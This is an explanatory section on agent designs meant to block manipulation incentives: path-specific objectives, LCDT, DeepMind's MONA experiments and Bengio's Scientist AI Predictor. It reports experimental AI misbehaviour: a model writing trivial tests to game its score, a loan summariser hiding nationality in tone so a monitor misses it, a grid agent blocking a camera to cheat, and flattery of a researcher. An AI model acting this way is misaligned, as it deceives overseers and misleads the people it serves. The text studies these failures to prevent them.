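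### Ignoring reward that comes through changed minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, kept the ordinary reward but removed part of it from the agent's calculation. They call something in the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

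E[ U(a, Z(a)) ]

where *U* is total reward and Z(a) is the delicate state that results from the action. Under a path-specific objective, it maximises

E[ U(a, Z(d)) ]

where *d* is some default action, such as doing nothing. The agent still gets credit for its other effects, but it evaluates them as if the delicate state had developed without its interference.

In the simplest test of the path-specific objective, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates the value of pushing as if the person would still be on the path afterwards, so pushing has no benefit and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason,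 the agent takes the short way, because the objective lets it respond to changes in the delicate state (here, whether the person is on the path) without giving it a reason to cause them.

For the researcher, the delicate state might be her mood. Suppose a plain plan would earn a reward of 0.7 and a flattering version 0.9, but the flattering version would earn only 0.65 if the compliments didn't change her mood. The agent compares 0.7 with 0.65, so it prints the plain plan.

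The developer has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If only her mood is delicate, the agent can still mislead her about the drugs. If all her beliefs are delicate, the agent gets no credit for convincing her of something true, which was the reason for her visit. The developer also needs a causal diagram and an estimate of how her mood would have developed under the default action. When effects last beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate, but a simulation can.

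Farquhar and colleagues state that their method still allows by-products. It makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in the simulated news service built by David Krueger and his co-authors, treating readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate. Three ways of estimating the undisturbed interests all slowed the drift in what readers liked, with little effect on accuracy. Krueger's remedy of moving learners between copies of the environment also reduced drift at first, but eventually increased it by making the recommendations more accurate.

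None of the methods stopped the drift, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. An accurate recommender shows readers the same topics more often, so their interests change faster. Farquhar and colleagues also mention a person who happens to find radicalising articles the most interesting. A recommender would still choose those articles for this person even if it had no incentive to change their politics.

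### Treating other agents' decisions as fixed

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed protecting every decision that another agent makes, rather than asking the developer to list delicate beliefs. Their paper *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) modifies causal decision theory, which BoMAI uses to plan. When an LCDT agent evaluates an action, it removes from its causal model the action's effect on other agents' decisions, so it expects them to behave as it would have predicted before it chose. It treats its own later decisions the same way, so it can't plan to set up an opportunity for its future self.

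Shimi and Hubinger were mainly concerned with deception. Deceiving people is useful to an agent because it changes what they do, so an agent that calculates as if it couldn't change anyone's decisions has no reason to try. LCDT builds this false assumption into the way the agent chooses, so experience wouldn't correct it as it could correct a mistaken belief that the box is secure. The agent is still free to learn an accurate model of people.

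BoMAI couldn't simply adopt this rule. The researcher decides the score, so an LCDT agent would conclude that nothing it wrote could raise the score, and it would have no reason to prefer a good plan to a blank page. The agent needs a goal that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, such as passing a mechanical proof check or writing what a particular person would have written.

The developer also has to specify what counts as an agent. The researcher clearly counts, but a hospital committee and a share-trading program are less clear cases. If the AI models the committee as ordinary machinery, it can plan to manipulate the committee.

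The agent can still influence people as a by-product of its work, and LCDT may make some of this influence worse because the agent ignores people's foreseeable reactions. If adding dangerous instructions slightly improved its answer, it would give no weight to the chance that someone might read and follow them. A path-specific agent also ignores its influence, but only on the things its designer has marked as delicate.

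### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related approach in training experiments at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not have wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA gives an action credit only for

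reward at this step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer can think as far ahead as she likes, but must not wait to see what happens.

MONA's training is stricter than BoMAI's design if each printed answer is one step. BoMAI plans over the whole visit, so it might flatter the researcher in its first answer to get higher scores for the next 39. MONA's training would give the first answer no credit for those later scores.

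Farquhar and colleagues proved a simple version of this with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Under MONA, no such path passes through later states or rewards. One does pass through the current approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make a rater think a bad action is good.

In the first MONA experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. It earned high scores, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower scores but wrote better programs.

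The loan experiment is more relevant to the operator channel because it involved a hidden message. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with concern. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

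The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. It can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from DeepMind's published data for a neural network trained on this task:

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
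| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in these runs was nearly ideal because it was calculated from the correct behaviour. When Heath replaced this calculation with a learned approximation, the best agent still never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames insufficient training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating is also less impressive here, because an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it.

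Approval has to be based on a forecast, because basing it on outcomes restores the agent's incentive to influence people. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The summariser learned to signal nationality to that copy through the tone of its summaries. A prediction market could have the same problem, because traders who noticed the hidden message would correctly bet that the application would score well.

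The designer has to choose steps short enough for someone to judge, and find an overseer who can recognise useful actions in advance. This can limit what the agent learns. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct.

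MONA doesn't prevent flattery within one answer, so the by-product that Dai and Cohen argued about remains. Farquhar and colleagues add that MONA only removes an incentive. A model could still pursue a long plan because of a character it acquired in earlier training.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these designs start with a system that pursues reward, and then restrict which rewards count. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid creating such a system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the AI safety non-profit LawZero, and Cohen is one of his co-authors. Their proposal, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. They call it disinterested because they want it to have no stake in the effects of its predictions.

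The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after people use a prediction, and forbid developers to choose between versions on that basis. This rules out cross-episode selection as well as ordinary rewards for influence. What people do with the predictions can enter the data for a later Predictor, but only as evidence about the world. The data also distinguish "someone wrote that this drug works" from "this drug works", so that the Predictor treats people's claims and goals as things to explain rather than imitate.

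The Predictor still has to deal with self-fulfilling predictions. It treats the release of an answer as an event whose effects it can estimate like any other. A released probability *q* is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

which means that *q* is still the Predictor's estimate of *y*, given *x*, after it allows for people having read *q*. In the researcher's case, 60% and 1% are both consistent. Bengio and colleagues don't leave that choice to the Predictor. A separate program chooses according to written rules that people can inspect. If no answer is consistent, because she would always do the opposite of what she read, the program can choose the one that comes closest. Someone still has to decide which future to announce, as Demski's intern said, but people can at least read and dispute the rule.

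Bengio and colleagues define indifference to consequences as a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely before training and fit the past equally well, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor publishes any chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. The predictor could steer the number towards +10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every announcement would be accurate. A predictor that obeys the symmetry can't do this, because it has to pull towards −10 as strongly as towards +10. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection this definition gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

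They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

For Predictors that fit the data about equally well, *R* is the largest share that would be dangerous before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue only informally that *C* and *R* are small. They reason that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to occur by accident when nothing in training rewards them. This argument is persuasive for an elaborate plot but less so for a simple habit such as overstating the benefits of AI advice, because that one habit could produce thousands of related errors.

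Unlike the other designs, the proposal includes a check on by-products. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. The guardrail could stop an answer likely to lead the researcher to poison a patient, even though the Predictor never aimed at that result. But people have to specify the harm first, and the data have to contain enough evidence for the Predictor to foresee it. Dai's bad but persuasive philosophical idea would be hard to describe in advance, and the Predictor might not classify it as bad.

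Bengio and colleagues give a theoretical argument without experiments, and they specify what the data labelling must achieve but not how to do it. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore presents Scientist AI as one component that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The guarantee also doesn't cover agents that people build with the Predictor. If a laboratory used the Predictor to plan answers that would earn high scores from the researcher, the complete system would have the same reason as BoMAI to win her over.
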